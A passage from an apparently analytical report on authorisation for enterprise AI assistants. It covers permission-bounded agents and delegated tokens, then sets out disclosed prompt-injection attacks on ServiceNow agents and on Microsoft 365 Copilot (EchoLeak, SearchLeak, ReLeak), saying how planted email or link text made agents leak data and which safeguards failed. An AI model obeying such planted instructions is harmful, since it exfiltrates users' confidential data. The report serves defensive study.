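When the same model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed. Taking a majority vote didn't reliably help. For Sonnet 5, the vote produced 66 wrongful disclosures, more than any single run. Only one person wrote the human labels, so another expert might have agreed with the models' labels in some cases, but that can't explain why the same model's labels changed between runs.

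Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model could draft each document's description while an accountable person approves the list of readers. They leave testing this arrangement to future work.

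## Suggesting and taking actions: business applications that offer only what the user may do

An assistant that can change a company's records can do harm without revealing any information. ServiceNow sells software that handles IT support and HR requests for large companies. In an internal security test in 2025, its staff persuaded an AI agent to change employees' salaries. Cross (2026), in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, attributes the result to a gap in permissions rather than to the model. The agent's job was to handle routine HR requests, and an agent that only needs to read salary records should not be able to change them.

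### A list of actions made for each user

One way to close such gaps is to let the model suggest or request only actions that the user may perform. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) do this with the Bounded Autonomy Layer (BAL), a program between the model and a business application. They built it into a customer-management application that serves several tenants. For each action, the application's developers write a contract, a fixed form that sets out the allowed fields and values, the permission the action needs and the function that carries it out.

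Suppose Tom's company adds BAL to its customer database, and Tom asks the assistant to change John's phone number.

1. **List.** The application checks Tom's permission for every action and gives the model only the actions that pass. Tom may update customers but not delete them, so the model never receives the delete action. If a check fails with an error, the application leaves that action out.
2. **Proposal.** The model chooses the update action and fills in the form with the name John and the new number.
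3. **Contract check.** BAL checks Tom's permission again, looks for missing fields and applies the same validation rules as the application's ordinary forms.
4. **Target.** Three customers are called John. BAL returns all three instead of picking the likeliest, and Tom chooses one.
5. **Confirmation.** If the company requires approval for this kind of action, BAL displays the planned change and waits. Tom can approve it or cancel, and his approval counts only in that conversation.
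6. **Execution.** BAL calls the application's existing service for updating customers. The application takes the workspace (a separate area for one group's records) from the page Tom has open, not from the model, and the server checks that Tom may use it.

The list of actions has to change whenever the user's permissions do. An early version of the system built the list once, at the start of a session, and missed later changes of role or workspace. The current version recalculates it after each change.

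### What the trials showed

Sohail and Haider ran 25 requests through BAL, then ran them again with the permission filter, validation and confirmation switched off. In both runs, GPT-4o-mini chose the actions and the application's own server checks stayed on. The counts below are calculated from the paper's totals and percentages. A forbidden request counts as correct if nothing changed.

| Kind of request | Requests | Correct with BAL | Correct with BAL's checks off |
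|---|---|---|---|
| Action the user may not perform | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Details missing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ambiguous name | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Several steps | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Record in another workspace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Routine task | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Action not yet published to the assistant | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **25** | **23** | **17** |

No harmful change reached the database with BAL, but two did when its checks were off, both affecting the wrong customer. When a user asked to change John's number, the model picked the wrong John and reported success. No permission check could have caught this, because the user was allowed to edit every customer named John.

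The forbidden actions failed in both runs because the server rejected them, even when the model could propose them. Hiding actions from the model therefore added no protection against unauthorised changes in these trials, but it did stop the assistant from offering users actions that would fail. One restricted user, with access to three of the six actions, asked to create a customer, and the assistant replied that it didn't have that capability yet. That reply is a little misleading because other employees can create customers through the assistant, and the user may wait for a new feature instead of asking an administrator for access.

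Sohail and Haider emphasise that the assistant completed fewer tasks without its safety checks. Part of the explanation is convincing. When a request to create a customer lacked an email address and phone number, BAL listed the missing fields, and the model asked the user for them. Without BAL, the model received only a general error and guessed, so the task took three exchanges instead of one. But two of the six extra tasks completed with BAL had several steps. With confirmation off, the software approved such tasks in under ten milliseconds and sent the actions in rapid succession. Those two tasks may have failed without BAL because of a fault in how this system runs without confirmation, which a developer could fix without asking the user anything.

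The trials were also small, with one application, one model and one attempt per request. Repeating them would matter little for permission and workspace checks, which are ordinary code, but more for ambiguous names, where the result depends partly on the model. BAL asked for clarification in only three of the four ambiguous cases. Zero harmful changes in 25 requests is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

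The paper reports that BAL took about six seconds for a routine action, compared with 81 seconds for a person, making it 13.5 times faster. The time for a person comes from published industry figures; nobody timed an employee using this application.

BAL also depends on the quality of its contracts and of the application underneath. One contract with missing default values caused five consecutive failed updates before the developers corrected it. The permission in the paper's main example covers creating customers in general, so any rule about a particular customer has to come from the underlying application. That application can have faults of its own, as ServiceNow's platform has. Arghire (2026), in *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities*, reports that the company fixed three flaws of the highest severity in August. Security NEXT's *「ServiceNow AI Platform」にSQLiなど複数脆弱性*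 (2026) reports that in September ServiceNow disclosed an authorisation fault that let outsiders extract data and gain higher privileges without logging in.

### Questions that a database has to answer

Some questions have no answer in any document. If Tom asks how many open orders a customer has, the assistant must turn his question into a database query, and the database computes the number. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, recommends that before the query runs, software outside the model check whether the user is authorised to see this customer, this area of the business and these fields.

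The assistant also has to run these checks before it asks which customer the user means. Suppose two companies match the name Tom typed, and one of them is in the database only because of a secret merger. If the assistant offers Tom both names, it has revealed the merger before running any query.

Ahmed compared two designs on 21 invented questions, with four roles and two databases. The direct agent turned each question into a query and ran it. The staged agent first checked permissions, identified the customer and confirmed that the available tables held the data needed to answer the question. If a check failed, it refused or asked for clarification.

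| Result | Direct agent | Staged agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes | 43% | 95% |
| Authorisation violations | 7 | 0 |
| Confident wrong answers | 8 | 0 |
| Accuracy on questions both agents answered | 90% | 90% |

The staged agent did better because it declined when it should, which the direct agent never did. It was no better at writing queries (last row). The percentages fit a test with ten answerable questions and eleven that called for a refusal or a clarification.

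The direct agent had no permission check, so the study shows what happens without one but doesn't test whether a check works better outside the model than inside it. Klisura and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to that question because their models tried to enforce a policy and still let forbidden queries through. In Ahmed's test, both agents received questions that had already been interpreted and answered them in under half a millisecond, which is too fast for a large language model. The results therefore apply to the software around the model, not to a complete assistant.

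### A sales total with regions missing

Permissions cause a different problem when the user is allowed to see only some of the data an answer depends on. Suppose Tom asks for the company's total sales for last quarter.

| Region | Sales | Tom may see them |
|---|---|---|
| North | €4.2 million | Yes |
| West | €2.9 million | Yes |
| South | €3.6 million | No |
| East | €1.3 million | No |

The correct total is €12.0 million. If the software removes the forbidden regions before adding up the sales, the assistant tells Tom that the company sold €7.1 million. Nothing has leaked, but the figure is 41% too low and looks complete. If the sales target was €11 million, Tom will conclude that the company missed it by a wide margin, when it actually beat it by €1 million. Permission trimming on documents carries less of this risk, because a missing document usually leaves a gap in the answer, whereas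 Tom can't tell from a total that rows are missing.

Ahmed calls this partial authorisation and gives three acceptable ways to handle it.

| Response | What Tom would receive | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A message that the assistant can't answer this question for him | He doesn't get even the figures he may see |
| Labelled partial answer | "Sales in North and West were €7.1 million" | Someone may drop the label when copying the number |
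| Request to narrow the question | An offer to report on North, West or both | It takes another exchange |

The study doesn't report how users respond to each option. A labelled partial answer seems best when the parts are useful by themselves, as regional sales are. Refusal is safer when a partial answer would mean little. If Tom asked which region sold the most, the assistant could compare only North and West. It would answer North, which is right, but only by luck. Asking Tom to narrow the question makes sense when the assistant can't tell which part he needs.

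Ahmed warns that the wording can also reveal that restricted data exists, as Copilot's reply about a confidential project did. The East region's existence is no secret at Tom's company, but a note that a total excludes the costs of closing the Leeds office would reveal the closure. It is therefore safer for the label to state what the number includes than what it leaves out.

A company could also let everyone see the total but restrict the regional figures. Tom would then get a correct answer to his question, but an employee allowed to see every region except East could work out East's sales by subtracting the other regions from the total.

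### How a token carries the user's identity

All these checks require the application to identify the user. Suppose Tom asks how much commission he earned in March. If the assistant uses a shared service account, the payroll system can't identify Tom as the user, and one mistake in the assistant's code can make it a confused deputy that uses the account's access to give Tom data he isn't allowed to see.

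With delegated authority, the assistant presents a token, which is a small digital record signed by the company's sign-in service. A typical exchange works like this:

1. Tom signs in, and the sign-in service confirms his identity to the orchestrator.
2. When the model requests the commission lookup, the orchestrator asks the sign-in service for a token for this task. The token names Tom as the user and the assistant as the program acting for him. It is valid only in the payroll system, only for reading, and only for a few minutes.
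3. The payroll system verifies the signature, the expiry time and that the token is meant for payroll. It then applies Tom's permissions and returns his commission.
4. If the model next needs the customer database, the orchestrator requests a new token, because the customer database would reject the one for payroll.

The short lifetime limits the damage if someone steals a token. The model never needs to see the token, so a planted instruction can't make the model reveal it. OGX likewise passes the user's authorisation from its server to each tool.

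A token identifies who is asking but doesn't show whether that person wanted the action, so a request caused by planted instructions still carries a valid token in Tom's name. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having an employee sign a sequence of instructions in advance. A program releases one instruction at a time and rejects any tool call that doesn't match it. In their tests, this reduced successful attacks to nearly zero. The method only works for tasks that someone can specify beforehand, such as a monthly financial report, and Weng and colleagues exclude agents that choose their tools freely.

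### ServiceNow agents that recruited other agents

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed how an attacker could exploit the delegated authority of ServiceNow's AI agents, which by default ran with the permissions of whoever started the conversation. An agent that couldn't finish a task alone could pass work to other agents in its team. ServiceNow automatically grouped agents deployed to the same chat channel into a team and made them discoverable to one another.

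Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, created a user who could open support tickets but not read other people's. As this user, he opened a ticket with instructions planted in its description. An administrator asked a simple agent to categorise the ticket. The agent followed the planted instructions and called a more powerful agent, which copied the text of a restricted ticket into Costello's own. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In other tests, he got agents to send data out by email and to give a user administrator rights.

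Every permission check passed because the administrator was allowed to read both tickets. The failure was in the delegation between agents, where the powerful agent received the administrator's permissions along with the task, but no sign that the task came from a stranger's ticket. AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents, notes that ServiceNow customers can set who may start an agent separately from what data it may access. Restricting who may start the agents wouldn't have helped here, because an administrator started the first one.

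ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". That is accurate but not very reassuring, because few customers would expect a ticket-sorting agent to be able to call on one that edits records. AppOmni advises companies to split agents into small teams with narrow tasks, and to require a person's approval before agents use powerful tools. It sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so it benefits from concern about them, but its main recommendations use settings that customers already have.

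### An email address accepted as proof of identity

AppOmni's second report, from January 2026, describes a flaw in how ServiceNow identified users. Employees can reach ServiceNow's chatbot from outside programs such as Slack, so the software has to link each outside user to the right ServiceNow account. AppOmni found that the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents shipped with the same secret credential for every customer. These connections linked anyone who presented the credential to the account that matched the email address they supplied, without requiring a password or a second proof of identity.

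An outsider who had the credential and an employee's email address could therefore act as that employee. Impersonation alone was of limited use, because the system sent its replies to an address the attacker didn't control, but the AI agents made it much more serious. ServiceNow gave customers an agent that could create records of any kind, and it would run for an impersonated administrator even if the company had never deployed it to a chat channel. AppOmni used it to create a new account with full administrator rights.

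The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it did so in the same conversation, so the impersonator could approve the change. The approval step that AppOmni had recommended as a defence against planted instructions gave no protection here, because the system had already accepted the attacker as the administrator. A confirmation stops an impersonator only if it requires something the impersonator doesn't have, such as the real administrator's phone. BAL's confirmation step would have the same weakness if someone took over Tom's session.

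AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* quotes ServiceNow's advisory, which says the company updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October. ServiceNow also gave updates to customers who run the software themselves. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the powerful agent, which Costello had also used in his ticket test.

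NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* gives ServiceNow's own severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score's components indicate that a working demonstration existed but that ServiceNow knew of no attacks. ServiceNow classed the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the agent better than the faulty identity check. Both needed fixing, because the identity check let the attacker in and the agent's broad powers determined what the attacker could do.

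AppOmni warns that customers may have built similar connections and agents, which ServiceNow's update wouldn't change. It recommends requiring a second proof of identity when linking accounts, reviewing new agents before deployment, and switching off unused agents. ServiceNow's management tool flags agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

### Google's proposal to decide on every action

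In the ticket attack, the administrator's permissions covered far more than categorising one ticket required. Valente and Zalewski (2026), who work on security at Google's parent company, Alphabet, call this problem "ambient authority" in *Beyond Zero*. An agent receives all of its user's permissions, which are often too broad already. The paper proposes deciding separately whether to allow each action on each item, for people as well as agents.

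The proposed system has two layers. Fixed rules set a minimum level of protection. Above them, an AI system looks at the user's job, current assignments and recent behaviour, and at how sensitive the item is. It can allow the action, deny it or challenge the user, for example by asking them to explain their purpose, touch a physical security key or get a manager's approval.

In the paper's example, an agent called SalesGenie may read sales reports, but it tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. Google's older approach, BeyondCorp, checks identity and device for each application, and would allow the request. Under Beyond Zero, the software finds that the user handles financial-services customers in one region, and that only the strategy and finance teams normally open this document. A rule requires anyone opening highly confidential material to have a matching work assignment.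 The user therefore has to confirm that they meant the agent to open the document, and then get permission from the team that owns it. If the user fails these challenges and a slower analysis finds signs of data theft, the system restricts the user's access.

This would probably have helped against the ticket attack, because copying a restricted ticket into a stranger's ticket has little to do with categorising a ticket. A challenge that requires a physical key would also have stopped AppOmni's impersonator, who could approve changes in the chat but couldn't touch the administrator's key.

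The drawback is that the company has to keep much more information accurate. Valente and Zalewski list the information their system needs but don't discuss what happens when it is wrong. The last column of this table gives the likely result of an error.

| Information | Source | If it is wrong or out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Job, team and seniority | HR records | Someone who changed teams keeps their old access |
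| Current assignments | Project-management records | Someone new to a project can't open its files |
| Sensitivity of each item | AI analysis of the contents | A secret file gets ordinary protection |
| Normal behaviour | Logs of past access | New duties look like theft |

An ACL needs an update when someone's access should change. Beyond Zero also needs one when someone's work changes, which happens more often. In a company of 5,000 people who each change assignments three times a year, that means recording 15,000 changes a year, or about 60 every working day. Google's approach is to have AI extract most of this information from existing records in advance, which also keeps access decisions fast. This reduces manual work but makes access depend on how the AI interprets those records. When Thornton and colleagues had models write access labels for a clinic's documents, the same model changed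 some of its decisions between runs.

False alarms are another problem. If an agent takes 500 actions a day for each employee and the system wrongly challenges 1% of them, each employee will face five needless interruptions a day.

The AI layer mostly adds restrictions to the fixed rules, but Valente and Zalewski also imagine it waiving some checks, such as the security key, when it rates the risk as low. If that rating is wrong, an attacker could get in.

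Valente and Zalewski also call for an industry standard for tying every request to a specific agent, user and task. The tokens described earlier already identify the user and the program. Adding the task would let a payroll system reject a salary change from an agent that was only supposed to answer a question about commission. They say Google is still moving to Beyond Zero, and they don't report how often the system makes mistakes or how much work it takes to maintain.

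## Hostile email and links: EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak

The ServiceNow ticket attack started from a user account inside the system. An outsider with no account could start an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email, because Copilot searches the user's mailbox along with the company's files. Suppose the buyer's email to Tom contains planted instructions, and Tom asks Copilot what commission he would earn on the buyer's order. The search returns both the email and the commission plan, because Tom has permission to open both. If the model follows the planted instructions, it prepares the plan's contents to be sent to the outsider.

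The participant rule from Bhatt and colleagues wouldn't catch this, because Tom is the only reader the software can detect. The data leaves as a side effect of displaying or saving the answer. For example, when a browser loads an image, it sends a request to the image's server. The address in that request can contain data, and whoever runs the server can read it.

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security companies disclosed three sets of flaws that made such theft possible in Copilot. Microsoft has fixed all of them.

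### EchoLeak: an email that nobody had to open

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, reported EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) to Microsoft in January 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it a zero-click attack because the victim didn't have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. The victim only had to ask Copilot a question that made its search return the email. Relevance ranking gave little protection, since an attacker can write an email that matches many common questions.

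The attacker could obtain anything in the context, which according to Ravia included the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from Microsoft Graph, and details such as the names of the user and the company. The attacker was still limited by the victim's permissions, so an email to Tom could have exposed the overshared restructuring notes but not the salary review.

Four barriers failed:

- **The injection classifier**, a separate model that looks for planted instructions before text reaches the assistant, took the email for ordinary business correspondence.
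- **Link removal** deletes links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link, but not every form that the page could display.
- **The content security policy** is a list that tells the browser where a page may load content from. It allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser therefore contacted only Microsoft, and Microsoft contacted the attacker's server.
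- **The source references** in Copilot's answer could have alerted the victim, but the planted text got the model to leave the email out of them.

The content security policy made the attack harder. It blocked the researchers' first attempt to send data straight to an outside server, and the route they then found through SharePoint worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. They had to keep searching Microsoft's services before they found a route that required nothing from the victim.

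Ravia compares the model to a program that runs with more privileges than the person using it, which makes EchoLeak another case of Hardy's confused deputy. Aim calls the problem "LLM scope violation". In EchoLeak, an email from outside the company determined what the model did with the company's internal data, over which it should have had no influence.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, dates the first repair work to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim disclosed the attack. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

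### SearchLeak: one click on a genuine Microsoft link

Varonis Threat Labs, the research group of the data-security company Varonis, disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) on 15 June 2026. The attack required one click on a link that contained the untrusted text. Many search pages accept a question in their web address, so opening a link also runs the search. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* explains that Copilot could treat text in the address as an instruction, search the data the victim was authorised to see, and put the results into outgoing requests.

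*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), Varonis's own account, lists email messages, meeting details, private company data and sign-in codes among the information at risk. Many services email these codes as a second proof of identity. An attacker who already had Tom's password for such a service could use a stolen code to get into his account if they were quick enough.

The link led to a real microsoft.com address, so it could pass the check employees learn to make before clicking. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) adds that phishing filters were unlikely to flag it for the same reason.

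Two further barriers failed after the click. Output cleaning is meant to remove dangerous elements from an answer before the browser can act on them, but here it ran too late. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes the fault as a race condition, meaning the result depended on which of two processes finished first. Output cleaning can fail this way even when its rules are sound. The data then left through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which fetched an outside address much as the Teams service had done in EchoLeak.

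Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in early June, before the disclosure, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. ThaiCERT knew of no attacks outside the research. It advises administrators to watch for unusual Copilot search links and to review who can access what. Reviewing access is the more lasting measure because it reduces what any later attack could reach.

### ReLeak: images, saved files and code

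Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that had found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team disclosed three more zero-click attacks in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) describes how all three began with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Instructions planted in the email then used the victim's access to confidential information. The attacks differed in how the data got out.

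In CVE-2026-124115, Copilot put confidential data into an image's address. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the request on to an outside server. Antipov notes that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but required a click.

**Saved files (CVE-2026-124132).** Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The planted instructions made it save a file containing a link with confidential data in it. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and in the tests this processing sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, without anyone opening the file. Closing the chat would not have stopped the leak.

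**Code (CVE-2026-78501).** Copilot can write and run short programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should prevent a program from affecting anything outside it. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic can enter or leave the sandbox. The researchers broke that isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

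Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) says the code flaw was repaired on 17 September, the saved-files flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November. The last two therefore remained open for about 12 to 16 weeks after Cato reported them. As with the earlier flaws, Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Cato knew of no real attacks.

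The researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Antipov doesn't say how much time this saved. But a defence that depends on attackers giving up will weaken if software can make the attempts for them.

### The barriers compared

The permission check is missing from the table below because it worked as designed in all five attacks.

| Barrier | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak: images | ReLeak: saved files | ReLeak: code |
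|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of planted instructions | Missed the email | Instruction in the link got through | Missed the email | Missed the email | Missed the email |
| Link removal or output cleaning | Missed some forms of link | Ran too late | Image still loaded | Link was inside a file | Data didn't leave through the answer |
| Limits on where the page may load from | Teams passed the request on | Bing passed the request on | Bing passed the request on | A server made the request, not the page | A program made the request, not the page |
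| Sandbox for code | Not involved | Not involved | Not involved | Not involved | Failed |

The limits on loading failed three times because the list approved Microsoft's own services, some of which would contact any address they received. A shorter list would have helped, as would approved services that didn't fetch unknown addresses. Reddy and Gujral suggest a relay that fetches an image only if the company's software has signed the exact address, with an expiry date. A planted instruction could still make the model write an address, but the relay would reject it as unsigned. This protection fails if the signing software signs whatever the model writes.

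In the last two columns, the data never passed through the page that the older barriers protected. Copilot could now save files and run code, and each ability had its own connection to the outside. A company could test its assistant's chat window thoroughly and still miss both connections.

### Why the severity scores disagree

Organisations rate software flaws from 0 to 10 on a common scale called CVSS, where 9 and above counts as critical.

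| Flaw | Score | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 9.3 | Microsoft |
| EchoLeak | 7.5 | Probably the US National Vulnerability Database |
| SearchLeak | 6.5 | Microsoft |
| SearchLeak | 7.5 | US National Vulnerability Database |
| ReLeak: code | 8.6, revised from 7.4 | Microsoft |
| ReLeak: images and saved files | No confirmed public score at disclosure | – |

The 9.3 score for EchoLeak, recorded in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), is based on an attack that has effects beyond the flawed component and gives the attacker some ability to alter data. The 7.5 score in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* includes neither. Both scores reflect serious data theft that requires no action by the victim.

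Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) explains that Microsoft lowered its score for SearchLeak because the attack needed action from the user, while the National Vulnerability Database assessed it as needing none. Microsoft's score fits the attack better on this point, because the user has to click. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft still labelled the flaw critical, which is possible because its severity labels are separate from the CVSS number.

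None of these scores measures how much a company stood to lose. A flaw scored 6.5 could do more harm at a company where everyone can open the restructuring notes than one scored 9.3 at a company with well-managed permissions.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a comment on Ravia's article of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison attributes such thefts to three conditions, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". The system has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker could have written, and it can send data out. If any one condition is missing, the theft fails.

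| Condition | What provides it in Copilot | How to remove it | What users would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Search across email and files | Keep company data out of the context | Answers about their own company |
| Untrusted text | Outside email, and links that carry a question | Keep outside text out of the context | Help with messages from customers |
| A way out | Images, saved files and code | Block every outgoing request | Outside images and some tools |

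Most of the barriers that failed in these attacks were meant to stop data from leaving. Blocking the Teams route would still leave Bing and saved files open. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June, and by 20 August Cato had reported another leak through Bing. Each fix was worth making because it closed a route. But private data and untrusted text were still in the same context, so the next route somebody found would work too.

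Willison says the same kind of theft had already appeared in a dozen products before EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral go too far when they describe such attacks as largely theoretical until then. Ravia makes the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click flaw of this kind in a major AI application.

Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, blamed the design of current AI agents, which process trusted and untrusted data in the same step. According to The Decoder, he told Fortune that he "would be terrified" if he were in charge of a company about to deploy such an agent. Gruss thinks the fix is a new architecture, or at least a clear separation between instructions and data. Designs such as CaMeL attempt this.

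Separating the user's instructions from retrieved content would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the link put the attacker's text where Copilot expects the user's question. A simpler precaution is to display any question that comes from a link and wait for the user to submit it. Some users would submit it without reading, but the search would no longer start by itself.

### Whether layers of imperfect barriers are enough

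Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made" between EchoLeak and ReLeak. Its researchers say that Copilot still couldn't reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that Microsoft's protections against planted instructions stopped none of the three new attacks.

Microsoft says it defends in layers, so that if one barrier fails, the others can still stop the attack. In theory, if four barriers each stopped 90% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in 10,000 would get past all four. That calculation applies to an attacker who sends a single untested email. Aim's researchers instead worked on one barrier at a time, kept whatever got through, and combined the results. Once such a combination works, an attacker can reuse it against other victims until someone fixes the weaknesses it exploits.

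Reddy and Gujral also recommend layers, and provide a table of which defences would stop which step of EchoLeak. The table offers little evidence for the approach, because they say they ran no experiments, although one sentence refers to "our tests". They also contradict themselves about one of the most promising defences. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, but their table marks much the same measure as a failure against zero-click theft. The text is more convincing, because the model can't follow instructions in an email that never enters its context.

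The discoverers have a commercial interest in this argument. Cato sells security products for AI applications and agents, and Ravia's article on EchoLeak recommends Aim's own guardrails. Varonis, which according to UNU also found the CoSnitch flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, sells data security. The flaws are not in doubt, since Microsoft repaired every one. The verdict on progress is less certain because it rests on the attacks that worked. These disclosures can't show whether Copilot became harder to attack without figures for how many attempts it resisted in 2025 and 2026.

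The lack of known victims is more reassuring for EchoLeak than for ReLeak. In several of these attacks the data left through Microsoft's own servers, so a customer checking for connections to unfamiliar addresses might have found nothing. Microsoft is much better placed to check, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers. For ReLeak, the statement comes from Cato, which can say only that it knows of no cases.

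Still, layers are hard to defend as a complete answer, because the first one failed in every attack and the others had to block every route by which data could leave. They slow attackers and make attacks harder, but they don't change the outcome once an attacker finds a gap.

### Keeping outside email out of the context

In August 2026 Microsoft introduced an option that lets a company keep all external email out of Copilot's context. This removes the untrusted text that EchoLeak and ReLeak depended on, whether or not the routes for leaking data have been closed. A company that switched it on in August would presumably have been protected from ReLeak during the months before Microsoft finished the repairs.

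The option is off by default, so it protects only companies whose administrators know about it and accept its drawbacks. For Tom the drawbacks are serious, because much of his work is email from customers, and Copilot could no longer summarise it or help him find an old order. That is a reasonable argument against forcing the setting on everyone. But the default leaves the companies least attentive to security most exposed, as happens with old sharing links. Administrators who switch the option on should test it with a harmless message from an outside account, and repeat the test if it fails, given the delays Redmond found.

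It also covers only one source of untrusted text. It would not have stopped SearchLeak, whose instructions came in a link, and it would not stop text planted in a message from a colleague's compromised account, because that message comes from inside the company.

Reddy and Gujral propose a less drastic rule. The software would sort material by how far the company trusts its origin, and each answer would draw on only one group. Internal sources would be the default, and Copilot would use outside email only when the user asked for it. For Tom, the rule would work like this:

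| Tom's request | Material needed | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how the company decides on pay rises | Pay policy | Copilot answers from internal files |
| Summarise the buyer's email | Customer email | Copilot answers from the email alone |
| Work out my commission on the buyer's order | Customer email and commission plan | Copilot can't answer without mixing the two |

In the second case, planted instructions could still spoil the summary, but the context would contain no company files to steal. This works only if the rule covers the whole conversation. If Tom asked for the summary first and then asked about pay in the same chat, the buyer's email would still be in the context when the pay policy was added. EchoLeak could take data from the chat history in the same way, so the order of the questions makes no difference. The software would have to start a new conversation,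 or remove the email and everything the model had written based on it.

The third request is the difficult one, and it is an ordinary request for a salesperson to make. Reddy and Gujral would allow mixing with authorisation, which means asking Tom. He has no reason to refuse, because he wants the answer and can't see anything unusual in the email. To help him safely, the software would have to let the model take the order size from the email but stop the rest of the email from influencing what the assistant does.

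## Separating instructions from data by design: CaMeL and information-flow control

Prompt isolation aims to let an assistant use the order size from the buyer's email without obeying instructions planted in it. Older methods try to make the model ignore those instructions, while newer designs separate instructions from data in the software around the model.

### Marking untrusted text and training models to ignore it

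Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, puts markers around untrusted text or encodes it, and tells the model to treat text in that form as material to read. The method adds little overhead, and Google still uses it in Chrome's AI agent alongside newer protections. However, *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) found that spotlighting gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, no protection when the planted text imitated the vocabulary of the surrounding document.

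SecAlign, also from 2024, instead trains the model to prefer responses that ignore planted instructions over responses that obey them. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a published model trained this way, in about 2,000 simulated tasks. Training reduced the success rate of ordinary planted instructions from 18.7% to zero. But when the planted text was written to take effect only after a later user message, 11.8% of attacks still worked. By then the instruction was part of the conversation history, and the message that triggered it came from the user, whom the model had been trained to obey.

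*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that attackers who can see how a defence responds and revise their text get past these methods far more often than fixed test attacks do. But *SecPO* (2026) reports that a new training recipe cut the average success rate of three such attacks from 89.6% against Meta-SecAlign to 10.5%. At that rate, a persistent attacker would still get through.

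### How CaMeL carries out a request

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, assumes that planted text will sometimes fool a model. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern that Willison proposed in April 2023, in which one model plans and a second, isolated model reads untrusted text. CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan and checks each action.

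Suppose Tom asks the assistant to send meeting minutes to the address in Bob's email. Bob is a colleague who attended the meeting, but his email quotes an outsider's message containing text planted to divert the minutes to another address.

1. **Plan.** The planning model sees Tom's request and a description of the available tools. It doesn't see the email. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might look like this:

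```
minutes = find_file("meeting minutes")
email   = latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_reader("Which address does Bob give?", email)
send_email(to=address, attachment=minutes)
```

2. **Fetch.** The interpreter runs the first two lines. It tags each result with its source and with the people who may read it. Tom, Bob and Ines may read the minutes.
3. **Read.** The isolated model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so the planted text can't make it send anything, but it might return the outsider's address instead of Bob's.
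4. **Track.** The interpreter tags the address as coming from the email. The planning model never sees the address itself.
5. **Check.** Before sending, the interpreter applies the company's policy for email. Under a policy that lets a file go only to people who may read it, Bob's address passes and the outsider's fails.

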